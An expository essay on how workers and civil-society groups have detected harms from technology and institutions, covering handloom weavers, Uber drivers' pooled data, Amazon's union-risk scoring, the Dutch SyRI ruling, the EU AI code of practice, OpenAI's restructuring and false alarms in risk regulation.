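In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made yarn so cheap that the cotton trade needed many more handloom weavers, who worked at home. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe the years from about 1780 to 1800 as the weavers' golden age, when they reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Their average weekly wage then fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820. Weavers earned twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806, but less than them by 1820.

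The weavers said so early. They campaigned for a legal minimum wage, which the House of Commons rejected in 1808, and their protests peaked in 1818 and 1819. Many economists were more optimistic because of what had happened in spinning. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but the growing cotton trade soon employed the people those machines displaced, many of them in weaving.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, shared this optimism. In 1817 another economist, John Barton, wrote to him that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the argument, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce that demand. He did not accept that machinery could harm workers until 1821, 13 years after Parliament had turned the weavers down, when he added a chapter saying so to his *Principles of Political Economy*.

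It is unclear whether Ricardo learned anything from the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson think events probably changed his mind, including the weavers' protests and the evidence of poverty he came across on a parliamentary committee. But historians haven't identified when he changed it, and Barton had already given him the theory.

The weavers were right that their wages had fallen. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a week's earnings in 1818–1825 bought little more than a third as much food as in 1797–1804. Weavers who gave evidence had a reason to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for them reported the same decline.

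Machines were less clearly to blame at first. Pay for weaving muslin in Bolton was already falling soon after 1800, when almost nobody wove cotton by machine. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, or one power loom for every 88 weavers, and even in 1820 it had only one for every 17. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, so competition from newcomers probably caused much of the early fall in pay. The weavers of 1808 had noticed their income falling, but they could hardly have observed the effects of a machine that few people were using.

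Workers also knew they were losing control over their work, which Ricardo largely ignored when he wrote about wages and employment. Weavers who left their handlooms for factories could no longer choose their own hours. Hundreds of thousands stayed at their handlooms after factories began to pay better. Some may have been holding on to their independence, but cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, so there were too few factory jobs for most of them. Cotton spinners had complained about power even earlier, telling a parliamentary committee in 1780 that small spinning jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patented machines "generally in the Hands of the Rich". They were right that the rich would own the factories, though their fear for their jobs mostly proved wrong.

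Ricardo's new chapter did not help the weavers, whose average wage fell to about 6 shillings by 1830. They couldn't legally bargain collectively while their pay was falling fastest, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Their frustration with Parliament fed a wider campaign for political reform. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to support it, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force, an event known as the Peterloo Massacre. Wages across the economy did not begin to rise steadily until the mid or late 1830s.

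### What Uber drivers suspected

Uber drivers in Britain used to know how much of each fare the company kept, because Uber set fares by distance and time and took a fixed cut, first 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. Its software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance that either side will cancel and other factors the company doesn't disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and has since banned them from asking.

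*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop held a few months after the change, at which 15 drivers discussed charts of their work data. One had asked a passenger what she had paid. She said £64, and he had received £32. Others thought they were waiting longer between trips and blamed Uber for recruiting too many drivers. Some suspected that the software offered them less work after they turned trips down, and one wondered, "Is the system trying to ignore me?"

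None of the drivers could check their suspicions. A driver who lost half of one fare to Uber didn't know whether this was typical, and one who waited 40 minutes for a trip couldn't tell whether the software was punishing him or the evening was just quiet. Uber had advertised a 25% cut for years, and the drivers' only evidence against that figure was a few awkward conversations with passengers.

Officials and academics already knew about parts of the problem. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, including while they wait for trips. Uber still pays them only from the moment they accept a trip, so it can add drivers without paying for the extra waiting time. Economists found in 2018 that dynamic pricing could reduce drivers' income, but nobody outside Uber knew how it was affecting pay in Britain.

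### Getting the records out

In the UK and the EU, anyone can use a *data subject access request* to demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. One driver's copy is difficult to interpret and reveals nothing about other drivers. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, avoided these problems by making requests for many drivers at once.

Each driver signed a statement allowing the organisation to act for them. Getting Uber to respond took negotiation, and such requests often require complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Uber typically sent more than 40 files per driver, in formats that few people could read. Binns and his colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, wrote software to clean and combine the files on a laptop that stayed in Worker Info Exchange's office. The software removed names and replaced each driver's identifier with a code that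 Worker Info Exchange, but not the researchers, could trace back to the driver. Uber's files didn't link fares to drivers' payments, so the researchers matched them by time.

The resulting record covers more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers also influenced what the researchers measured. For example, drivers at the workshop raised waiting time and how often drivers accepted trips, so the researchers looked at both.

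| What drivers suspected or predicted | What the pooled records showed |
|---|---|
| Uber takes more than 25% | The mean cut stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29% |
| Uber sometimes takes half the fare | It did on some trips, and on others it made a loss |
| Drivers wait longer for work | Waiting rose by over an hour a week after 2022 |
| Refusing trips leads to worse offers | Drivers whose pay held up accepted slightly more trips, which doesn't prove it |
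| New drivers will accept badly paid trips | Drivers who joined after the change had higher hourly pay than established ones |

### Less pay and a bigger cut

After adjusting for inflation, Binns and colleagues found that Uber drivers' average pay for each hour logged in fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Average pay for each hour that Uber treats as work fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from unpaid waiting. Drivers paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of these amounts.

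Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before it.

Uber's cut is harder to summarise because two averages of it differ. Suppose Uber used to take 25% from each of five drivers, and now takes 29% from four of them and 9% from the fifth. The mean is still 25%, but four drivers are paying more. Something like this happened among the drivers in the study, of whom only 46% still kept 75% or more of their fares on average.

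Uber also took a larger cut of expensive fares. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 passengers paid, or 34%. This helps explain how the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on a trip could rise by 38%, from £8.47 in the period up to February 2022 to £11.70 after dynamic pricing began, while its average cut stayed the same. Inflation was high between those periods and may account for part of the increase.

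Drivers had also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in later years. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and negative scores are worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. Models trained on 2023 trips did well for 2024, so drivers may eventually learn the new pattern.

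The collapse in 2023 is so large that dynamic pricing may not fully explain it. Models trained on trips from 2016 and 2017 scored 0.68 and 0.79 for 2023, which we wouldn't expect if the new system had made old knowledge useless. Uber changed how it recorded fares in February 2022, which may have made the models trained on that year's trips less accurate.

That change also left a one-year gap in the figures for Uber's cut, just before dynamic pricing began. The study covered only 258 of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and they had volunteered, perhaps because they already had problems with Uber. Binns and colleagues say they can attribute the variation in Uber's cut to dynamic pricing, but not the fall in pay or the longer waits. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time. Like the handloom weavers, the drivers faced both new technology and many new workers.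 For the drivers, the effects of the two are hard to separate even in principle, because Uber both sets the prices and decides how many drivers to admit.

### Uber's reply and Dubal's theory

Before the study came out, an Uber spokesman responded to press reports that the company was taking as much as 47% of some fares. He said that this was not the case "when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's cut had "remained stable for many years". The study's mean of 25% supports him. But drivers were complaining about individual trips, and a weekly average does not show how much Uber's cut varies from trip to trip.

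Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average weekly cut, but it still doesn't show its cut of each trip. Uber's figure differs from the researchers' because Uber first subtracts passengers' discounts and charges such as tolls. Worker Info Exchange has used the study in its campaigning and has called on city governments to publish better data on companies like Uber.

Many drivers fear what the legal scholar Veena Dubal calls *algorithmic wage discrimination*, in which software pays people different hourly wages for broadly similar work. The formulas keep changing, and they use data on each worker's location and behaviour as well as on supply and demand. Dubal thinks this makes work resemble gambling, because workers can't calculate what they will earn and the company knows much more than they do about the odds. She contrasts this with older systems in which people doing the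 same job could at least find out that they were earning different amounts.

Dubal published an essay on this in January 2023, a month before Uber changed its prices in London, so the London drivers were not the first to describe the problem. But she had developed the idea over years of research among drivers who were organising in California, and they supplied much of the evidence.

The Oxford study doesn't prove that Uber sets pay individually for each driver, because pay could also vary with the time, the route or the traffic. But Uber's chief executive has come close to confirming the drivers' suspicion. On a call with investors in February 2024, he talked about targeting different trips to different drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, and about "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Researchers could test for individual pay by asking drivers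 to wait in the same place and compare what Uber offers them for the same trip.

### How Amazon predicts union activity

Garfield Hylton, a 62-year-old worker at Amazon's warehouse near Coventry, has long known that the company records every item he scans and every pause between scans. But he learned only from his union, the GMB, that Amazon also seems to use AI to estimate how likely the warehouse is to unionise (Breese, 2026, *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses*).

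Unions had been warning about Amazon's monitoring for years. In May 2024, more than 20 union leaders from 11 European countries asked data protection authorities to step up their oversight of it (UNI Global Union, *Over 20 Union Leaders Demand Europe Crackdown on Amazon’s Invasive Worker Surveillance*, 2024). Amazon played the issue down. One of its policy chiefs repeatedly told British MPs that surveillance of workers was not the "primary focus" of its monitoring systems, according to GMB (2022).

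Journalists had already found evidence that Amazon also monitored unions. The American Prospect (2025) describes a 2020 memo, obtained by Vox, about software that would combine around 40 datasets, many of them about unions. Anyone who had followed this reporting had reason to suspect a system like the one revealed in 2026.

Amazon's internal documents on training managers to spot union activity came to light through a legal dispute. In July 2025 the labour board of British Columbia allowed the Canadian union Unifor to represent workers at an Amazon warehouse in Delta, near Vancouver, without a vote, because Amazon had interfered with the union's campaign. During the dispute over a first contract that followed, Unifor tried to use four of the training documents in its complaints. The board refused to allow this in May 2026, on the ground that the complaints had not been about training. Sagan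 (2026), in *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity*, reported on 1 June that the documents included lists of sites at risk of union activity, with Delta in the highest category.

The system's name, Atlas, and most of the details came out that autumn, after Unifor gave the documents to the news site Truthout. In *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*, Rosenblum (2026) writes as an opponent of the company but quotes the documents at length. Atlas takes in hundreds of pieces of data about each warehouse, including injuries, staff turnover, the temperature indoors, local minimum wages and whether workers at a nearby site are organising. It also analyses what workers write on Amazon's internal message board, in answers to its daily questions and on public forums such as Reddit. AI picks out common phrases, and the system counts how many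 people react to each comment.

Managers also report signs of organising, such as people signing union cards or approaching management as a group, and each event gets a severity score. Atlas combines everything into a score from 100 to 900, where a low score means a high risk, and assigns the warehouse to one of five tiers. The documents date from 2024, when 16 sites, including Hylton's, were in the riskiest tier. For one on Staten Island, New York, the system listed workers' main concerns as bathroom breaks, equipment, rest breaks, management and temperature.

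Amazon told Breese that Atlas analyses only whole sites. It said it does not track individual employees' "opinions, affiliations or union membership", and that the system helps it see where workers need support. It told Sagan that it had followed the law.

The documents partly support Amazon, since the scores apply to buildings, but they also refer to a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion". In separate training material, managers are asked to find employees who influence their colleagues and talk to them often, in the hope that they will volunteer useful information. Managers are also told not to spy on workers or threaten them. A company could use site scores to decide where to send managers, who could then learn about individual workers in conversation, without the software storing any names.

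The documents also don't show how accurate Atlas's predictions are. According to Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026), Hylton's warehouse was in the top tier because of an "active organising campaign". Workers there had gone on strike in January 2023, so Amazon could tell without AI that they might strike again. It is harder to predict which warehouses with no organising campaign will have one next year, and Amazon hasn't published any results on that.

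### Does monitoring silence people?

EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, argues that monitoring of this kind could discourage workers from organising. It lists other employers, including the meal-kit company HelloFresh and the supermarket chain Whole Foods, which Amazon owns. If EPIC is right, monitoring also weakens workers' ability to give early warning of structural risks. A worker who thinks her employer is looking for signs of a union may stop complaining on the message board, and then her colleagues and union officials won't find out that several workers have the same complaint.

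But monitoring can't deter people who don't know about it. Even Hylton, a union member who expected Amazon to record his work, learned about Atlas only in 2026. If the system has discouraged anyone from speaking, much of the effect may have begun when journalists revealed it. Researchers could look for this by counting critical posts on public forums for Amazon workers before and after the disclosures, and comparing the change with that among other companies' warehouse staff. Posts on the internal board would be better evidence, but Amazon holds those.

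Atlas could also weaken warnings without silencing anyone. Suppose workers at ten warehouses complain about heat. Amazon can see all the complaints, and can install fans only at the two warehouses where workers seem most likely to organise. Those workers are better off, but the complaints stop where people were most likely to act on them, and workers at the other eight may never learn that the problem was widespread. An employer that wanted to help could use the same data to fix the problem everywhere. But the scale described in the documents ranks sites by the risk to Amazon, and the hottest warehouse isn't necessarily the one closest to forming a union.

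The workers in Delta organised anyway. In August 2026, British Columbia's labour board ordered binding arbitration over Amazon's objections, according to *Amazon, workers ordered by B.C.'s labour board to reach deal* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *Amazon Workers In B.C. Have Made Labour History* (King, 2026) reported that by November they had the first collective agreement at any Amazon facility in North America. Wages will reach 29 Canadian dollars an hour by the end of the three-year contract, according to *BC Amazon Workers Get Ground-Breaking First Collective Agreement* (Phan Nay, 2026). Monitoring evidently did not prevent the agreement, but the workers had unusually strong legal support. At a Staten Island warehouse where workers voted for a union in 2022, Amazon had still not agreed a contract in autumn 2026.

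### What pooling can and can't reveal

Pooling records helped the Uber drivers most with patterns of which each driver had seen only a few examples. The driver who got £32 from a £64 fare knew that Uber had taken half of that one fare. The pooled data showed that Uber repeatedly took shares this large, that it did so more often on expensive trips, and that it could still truthfully describe its average share as stable. No driver could have worked this out alone, and Uber had no reason to point it out. The data also showed that most of the fall in hourly pay came from time spent waiting, which the drivers had complained about but could not compare with their other losses.

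Researchers who pool workers' data still need to know what workers suspect. The files contained dozens of tables designed for Uber's purposes, and the researchers relied on the drivers' complaints to work out which ones mattered. A union that requests data without asking its members what has changed might study the wrong thing.

What workers can find out also depends on the law. Amazon workers in five European countries have made coordinated access requests like the drivers', according to UNI Europa's *Under the GDPR, Amazon workers demand data transparency*. These requests cover only personal data. If Amazon is right that Atlas stores none, the requests could not have revealed Atlas, however many workers took part. A warehouse worker learned of it only through a lawsuit in another country. Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024) note in *What do data rights do for workers?* that unions increasingly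 demand rights over data, but that people have questioned how these rights relate to employment law and the labour movement's wider work. In both modern cases, data or documents were most useful to workers who already had an organisation supporting them.

All of these workers looked beyond their own pay to some extent. The weavers came to blame their poverty on a Parliament they couldn't vote for. At the Uber workshop, one driver said the company was robbing "us and the customer", which suggests he saw a shift in power between the platform and everyone who used it. Hylton told Breese that an employer should not interfere with workers' decision to unionise "in a democracy". If many large employers could detect organising early and stop it, workers across the economy would find it harder to resist other losses of power, including those caused by AI.

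But none of them is on record as warning that people in general might permanently lose their influence. Ricardo came closer in a private letter of June 1821, where he considered what would follow if machinery could do all the work that people then did, and concluded that "there would be no demand for labor". He had probably learned from the weavers' experience, but he was the one who extended the argument to all work.

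## Case reports: civil society on surveillance and institutional capture

A warehouse worker knows that he carries a scanner, but citizens may never learn that officials have searched their tax and housing records. Few citizens follow the drafting of a technical code or a change in a company's legal structure. Rights groups and campaigners watch such things on their behalf, as they did with a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, the European Union's code for the most capable AI models, and OpenAI's plan to loosen its ties to a charity.

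### A secret search for welfare fraud

The Dutch government used SyRI ("system risk indication") to decide whom to investigate for benefit and tax fraud. The system combined records that public bodies already held. The judgment that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), lists 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, housing, education, debts and health insurance.

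A SyRI project usually covered one neighbourhood, and at least two agencies, such as a city and the tax authority, had to request it from the social affairs minister. A foundation merged their files and replaced names and addresses with codes. Software then gave people points for each *risk indicator*, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a threshold. The foundation restored the identities of the people flagged, and ministry analysts removed the cases they considered mistaken. The agencies received *risk reports* on the rest. They couldn't penalise anyone based on a report alone, but the ministry could keep it for two years without telling the person it covered.

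Low water use was one possible indicator of fraud, because it might mean that a claimant was really living with a partner elsewhere. Vervloesem (2020) points out in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* that it might also mean a frugal household or a broken meter. Suppose low water use earned three points, a car that seemed too expensive earned another three, and the threshold was five. Neither fact alone would interest an investigator, but together they would put the claimant on a list. The state gained this power by linking files, without any agency collecting new data.

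Official advisers objected before the campaigners went to court. The data protection authority had criticised an earlier project that compared claimants' living arrangements with their water bills in 65 municipalities. Both the authority and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, then raised major objections to SyRI. The Council wrote in 2014 that there was "hardly any personal data that cannot be processed" under the rules, but the government went ahead with SyRI.

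In March 2018 several groups sued the state. They included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the Platform for Civil Rights Protection, Privacy First and an organisation that defends the privacy of psychotherapy patients. They also ran a media campaign called "Suspected from the outset". Freedom of information requests by the Platform showed that agencies had used SyRI mainly in low-income neighbourhoods, which the advisers could not have known in 2014.

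The trade union federation FNV joined the case later in 2018 and, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, brought contacts with residents of those neighbourhoods. Maureen van der Pligt of FNV told The Correspondent that many residents "had no idea at all" that anyone had examined their data. Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* reports that people in Rotterdam protested once they knew, and that the mayor stopped using SyRI there. The case is good evidence that organisations can detect surveillance, but the people under surveillance mostly hadn't noticed it.

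The state replied that SyRI only compared existing facts, using a simple decision tree, and that the law contained enough safeguards. It refused to disclose the risk model, even to the court, because fraudsters might change their behaviour. The judges said this left them unable to check the state's description.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It objected that outsiders couldn't verify how SyRI selected people, and that no independent body decided in advance whether a project needed so much data. A committee did advise the minister, but its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. This resembles institutional capture, except that the committee never had independent members to win over.

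The groups didn't win on every point. The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the state should use new technology against it. It assumed that SyRI wasn't using self-learning software at the time. It found a risk that SyRI would discriminate against poor people or immigrants, and that nobody could tell whether the safeguards were adequate, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against them.

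Tamara van Ark, the state secretary responsible, decided not to appeal. In her letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), she conceded that SyRI had not proved to be an efficient and effective tool. Vervloesem reports that agencies had completed only two of five projects under the law, and that the newspaper De Volkskrant found no new fraud cases from any of them. Van Ark still wanted a replacement. The day after her letter, the government introduced a bill on data sharing that opponents called "Super SyRI". *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Fahy and van Hoboken, 2021) describes the bill as arguably more invasive than SyRI. Parliament passed an amended version in 2024.

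### Families who already knew

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the people affected knew that something was wrong. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A parent who couldn't document a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority's automated system also flagged people with dual nationality as potential fraudsters, according to the *2020 Global Review of Constitutional Law*.

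Parents complained, filed objections and went to court. In 2017 the National Ombudsman took up the cases of more than 200 of them and recommended compensation. Yet the highest administrative court, part of the same Council of State that had objected to SyRI, kept upholding the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

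Officials could easily dismiss each complaint, since people accused of fraud usually deny it. Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little weight, and the authority's use of nationality suggests that this happened here. Each family could also see only its own debt, so a mother could not tell that the software had counted her second nationality against her, just as an Uber driver could not tell from his own fares how the company treated other drivers.

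The SyRI coalition won in less than two years by challenging the legislation itself, without having to prove that the state had wronged a particular resident. The parents had to contest their debts one by one, under a rule the courts had already approved. Their warning came many years before the officials' admission and concerned far greater harm, but it was much less successful. If we judged affected groups by their victories, we would underestimate how much they noticed.

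### Which risks belong in the EU's code?

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risks*. The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting, in working groups of companies, academics and civil society. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

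The main dispute over structural risk concerned fundamental rights. The first two drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that companies had to assess in every case. The third draft moved it, with other threats to fundamental rights, to a second list, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes as applying "only if you find it". The drafters explained that a model's developer cannot know all the ways other firms will use it, so those firms should answer for the effects on people's rights.

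This argument has some merit. A company that trains a language model may not know that a bank has used it to screen loan applicants, and the bank is better placed to test for bias. But if a thousand employers build recruitment software on the same model, they may all reject the same kind of applicant. Each employer would see only its own decisions, while the developer could test the model for the bias their software shares.

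Rights groups wanted discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to stay on the compulsory list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also protested when the drafters took these threats off it. Large technology companies complained that the drafts went further than the Act and would be hard to carry out. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reports in *Coded for Privileged Access* that Google raised concerns in a private meeting with the European Commission in January 2025. The group argues that civil society had only the appearance of participation, while the main developers had their own workshops with the chairs.

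The chairs had invited written comments from all participants. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned that suggestions accepted at that stage might not appear in the final text. They invited comments again on the third draft, due by 30 March 2025.

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final Code of Practice requires particular attention to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and write scenarios for those they identify. The code gives harm to democratic processes as one example of these other risks.

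None of the four is power concentration, mass unemployment or surveillance. A company could identify any of these as a risk to society, but it would have to decide that its own model posed the risk. None of the large companies in the *Unmitigated?* study acknowledged power centralisation, so few are likely to volunteer it. The AI Act also ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, whereas power concentration depends on who owns the model and whether customers can go elsewhere. Two equally capable models could therefore pose very different structural risks if a single company controls access to one and anybody can download the other, and an assessment of their capabilities would miss that difference.

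### When does lobbying become capture?

Technology companies had unusually good access to officials while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 (87%) were with industry and 12 (12%) with civil society. The group also reported that 66% of the meetings members of the European Parliament held on the AI Act were with corporate interests.

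The count shows unequal access, but not what anyone said or whether the meetings changed the law. Officials writing rules for a new technology need to talk to the companies that make it, and some of the 84 meetings may have been about research funding or chips. There are also many more companies than rights groups in Brussels. Because the count comes from 2023, it can't show who influenced the code, which the experts began drafting a year later.

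In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues treat industry participation as an important part of making policy, and use *regulatory capture* for cases where industry co-opts regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States about how capture might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, for instance through research funding. The experts worried most about capture leading to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursues some goals at the expense of others.

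On this definition, anyone alleging capture has to show that companies influenced a decision, that the decision would otherwise have been different, and that the public is worse off as a result. The evidence on the code supports only part of this. Companies had privileged access, if Corporate Europe Observatory is right, and the drafters weakened the provisions on fundamental rights. But the drafters gave a reason that a disinterested person could accept, and nobody has shown that they would have kept the original list if the companies had stayed silent.

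Industry also didn't get everything it wanted in the final text. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and that its measures went well beyond the AI Act. Many independent researchers consider the four priority risks catastrophic, so a longer list might have diverted attention from them. Still, the code concentrates on weapons and loss of control and leaves power concentration to companies' discretion, which fits the experts' worry about pursuing some goals at the expense of others.

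A researcher could test the charge of institutional capture by collecting the comments on each draft and tracing which ones the drafters adopted. Evidence of capture would be stronger if the drafters accepted companies' suggestions far more often than equally specific ones from rights groups. It would be stronger still if they had first rejected a change on its merits and then made it after a private meeting.

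### Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled. Its 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity that held shares in the company but no longer controlled it.

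Campaigners had seen the danger before that announcement. The consumer group Public Citizen first wrote to California's attorney general in January 2024. Two months earlier, the nonprofit's board had dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. In its later *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. On this view, the nonprofit had already lost most of its power, and the restructuring would only make the loss official.

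Two coalitions shared the concern but wanted different remedies. Eyes on OpenAI, which represents more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make the company transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It cited the health insurer Blue Cross of California, whose conversion from a nonprofit in the 1990s paid for two large health foundations. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the company, because a charity with money but no control could not stop an unsafe product. Some members of Eyes on OpenAI were foundations and charities, the kind of organisation that might benefit if billions of dollars went to charity in California, so they had an interest in the remedy they proposed, though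 that doesn't make their legal argument wrong.

OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. But ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many of the legal arguments in a petition by California nonprofits "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It noted that Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI company, was making some of the same arguments in court. OpenAI's lawyers later subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, asking about links to Musk.

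Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, had the legal power to object, but both announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) attributes the change of plan to their "engagement and prompting". Jennings had begun her review more than a year earlier, before OpenAI announced its original plan, so it's hard to say how much the coalitions added. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on questions of safety and security the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission.

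Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use these powers. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told reporters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest", and another critic said the safety committee needed more independence from the company. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The agreement with Delaware gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have at least two nonprofit directors who were not on that board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Altman said on the day of the deal that the company would most likely go public, which would give it many more shareholders to satisfy.

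In April 2026, weeks before a trial in Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in trying to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The 2025 settlement had left both attorneys general with a continuing role, and they had said they would watch whether OpenAI kept to its charitable mission.

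The campaigners' central forecast, that the nonprofit would lose control, is hard to score. OpenAI withdrew the plan that would have made it formally true, and making the forecast may have helped stop it from coming true. Public Citizen's stronger claim, that the nonprofit's control was already nominal, could still be right. The best evidence against it would be a case where the nonprofit stopped a profitable release or removed a director against the company's wishes.

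Of the three campaigns, this one came closest to a warning about catastrophe, because OpenAI says it is trying to build AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But OpenAI had already named the danger of concentrated power in its 2018 charter. The campaigners' contribution was to notice that a change in charity law and share ownership could remove one of the few formal protections against it. Some knew this as former employees, and others because they had seen a health insurer make a similar change 30 years earlier.

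### Warnings nobody remembers

All three campaigns were prominent enough for journalists, lawyers and campaigners to write about them, and much of the record comes from the campaigners themselves. A group that wrongly warned about a government database has little reason to publish the story. That matters because ten correct warnings would be impressive out of 12 but not out of 500.

Critics of regulation have kept lists of false alarms, though about chemicals and diseases rather than AI. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that fears about health or the environment were unfounded or had led to excessive regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the fear and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more)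 that the suspected risk did not exist.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

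Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They count four false alarms in 88 cases, or under 5%, but that figure depends heavily on their definition of a false alarm. Leaving out the cases they considered uncertain or mixed, 28 risks were real and 4 were false alarms, so one in eight was false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35%. Some of the 11 probably weren't false, so the true share lies in between. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox challenged an earlier version of their work in 2007.

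These percentages don't measure how often warnings in general turn out to be false. The 88 cases are alarms that critics had already singled out as mistaken, so false alarms should be more common among them than among all warnings. But the list also omits false alarms that people forgot before anyone criticized them.

The vaccine case is the most instructive for participation, although it falls outside Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm. In 1998 a study of 12 children reported that parents or doctors remembered the first signs of autism appearing soon after the MMR vaccination. The parents were closest to the children, and many had noticed a real change, but several much larger studies later found that they were wrong about its cause. No government banned the vaccine, but vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell, so the alarm did damage without any regulation. A translator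 who blames AI for a fall in her pay rates could also be wrong about the cause.

By contrast, the four regulatory false alarms came largely from experts. In 1976, American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic after 12 soldiers fell ill with a new strain. The government vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, but the epidemic never came. Scientists suspected the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in rats, and agriculture officials wrongly expected a maize disease to devastate the 1971 harvest. Early animal studies also raised doubts about irradiated food. Civil society did not raise most of these alarms, so they are not evidence that its own false alarms are rare.

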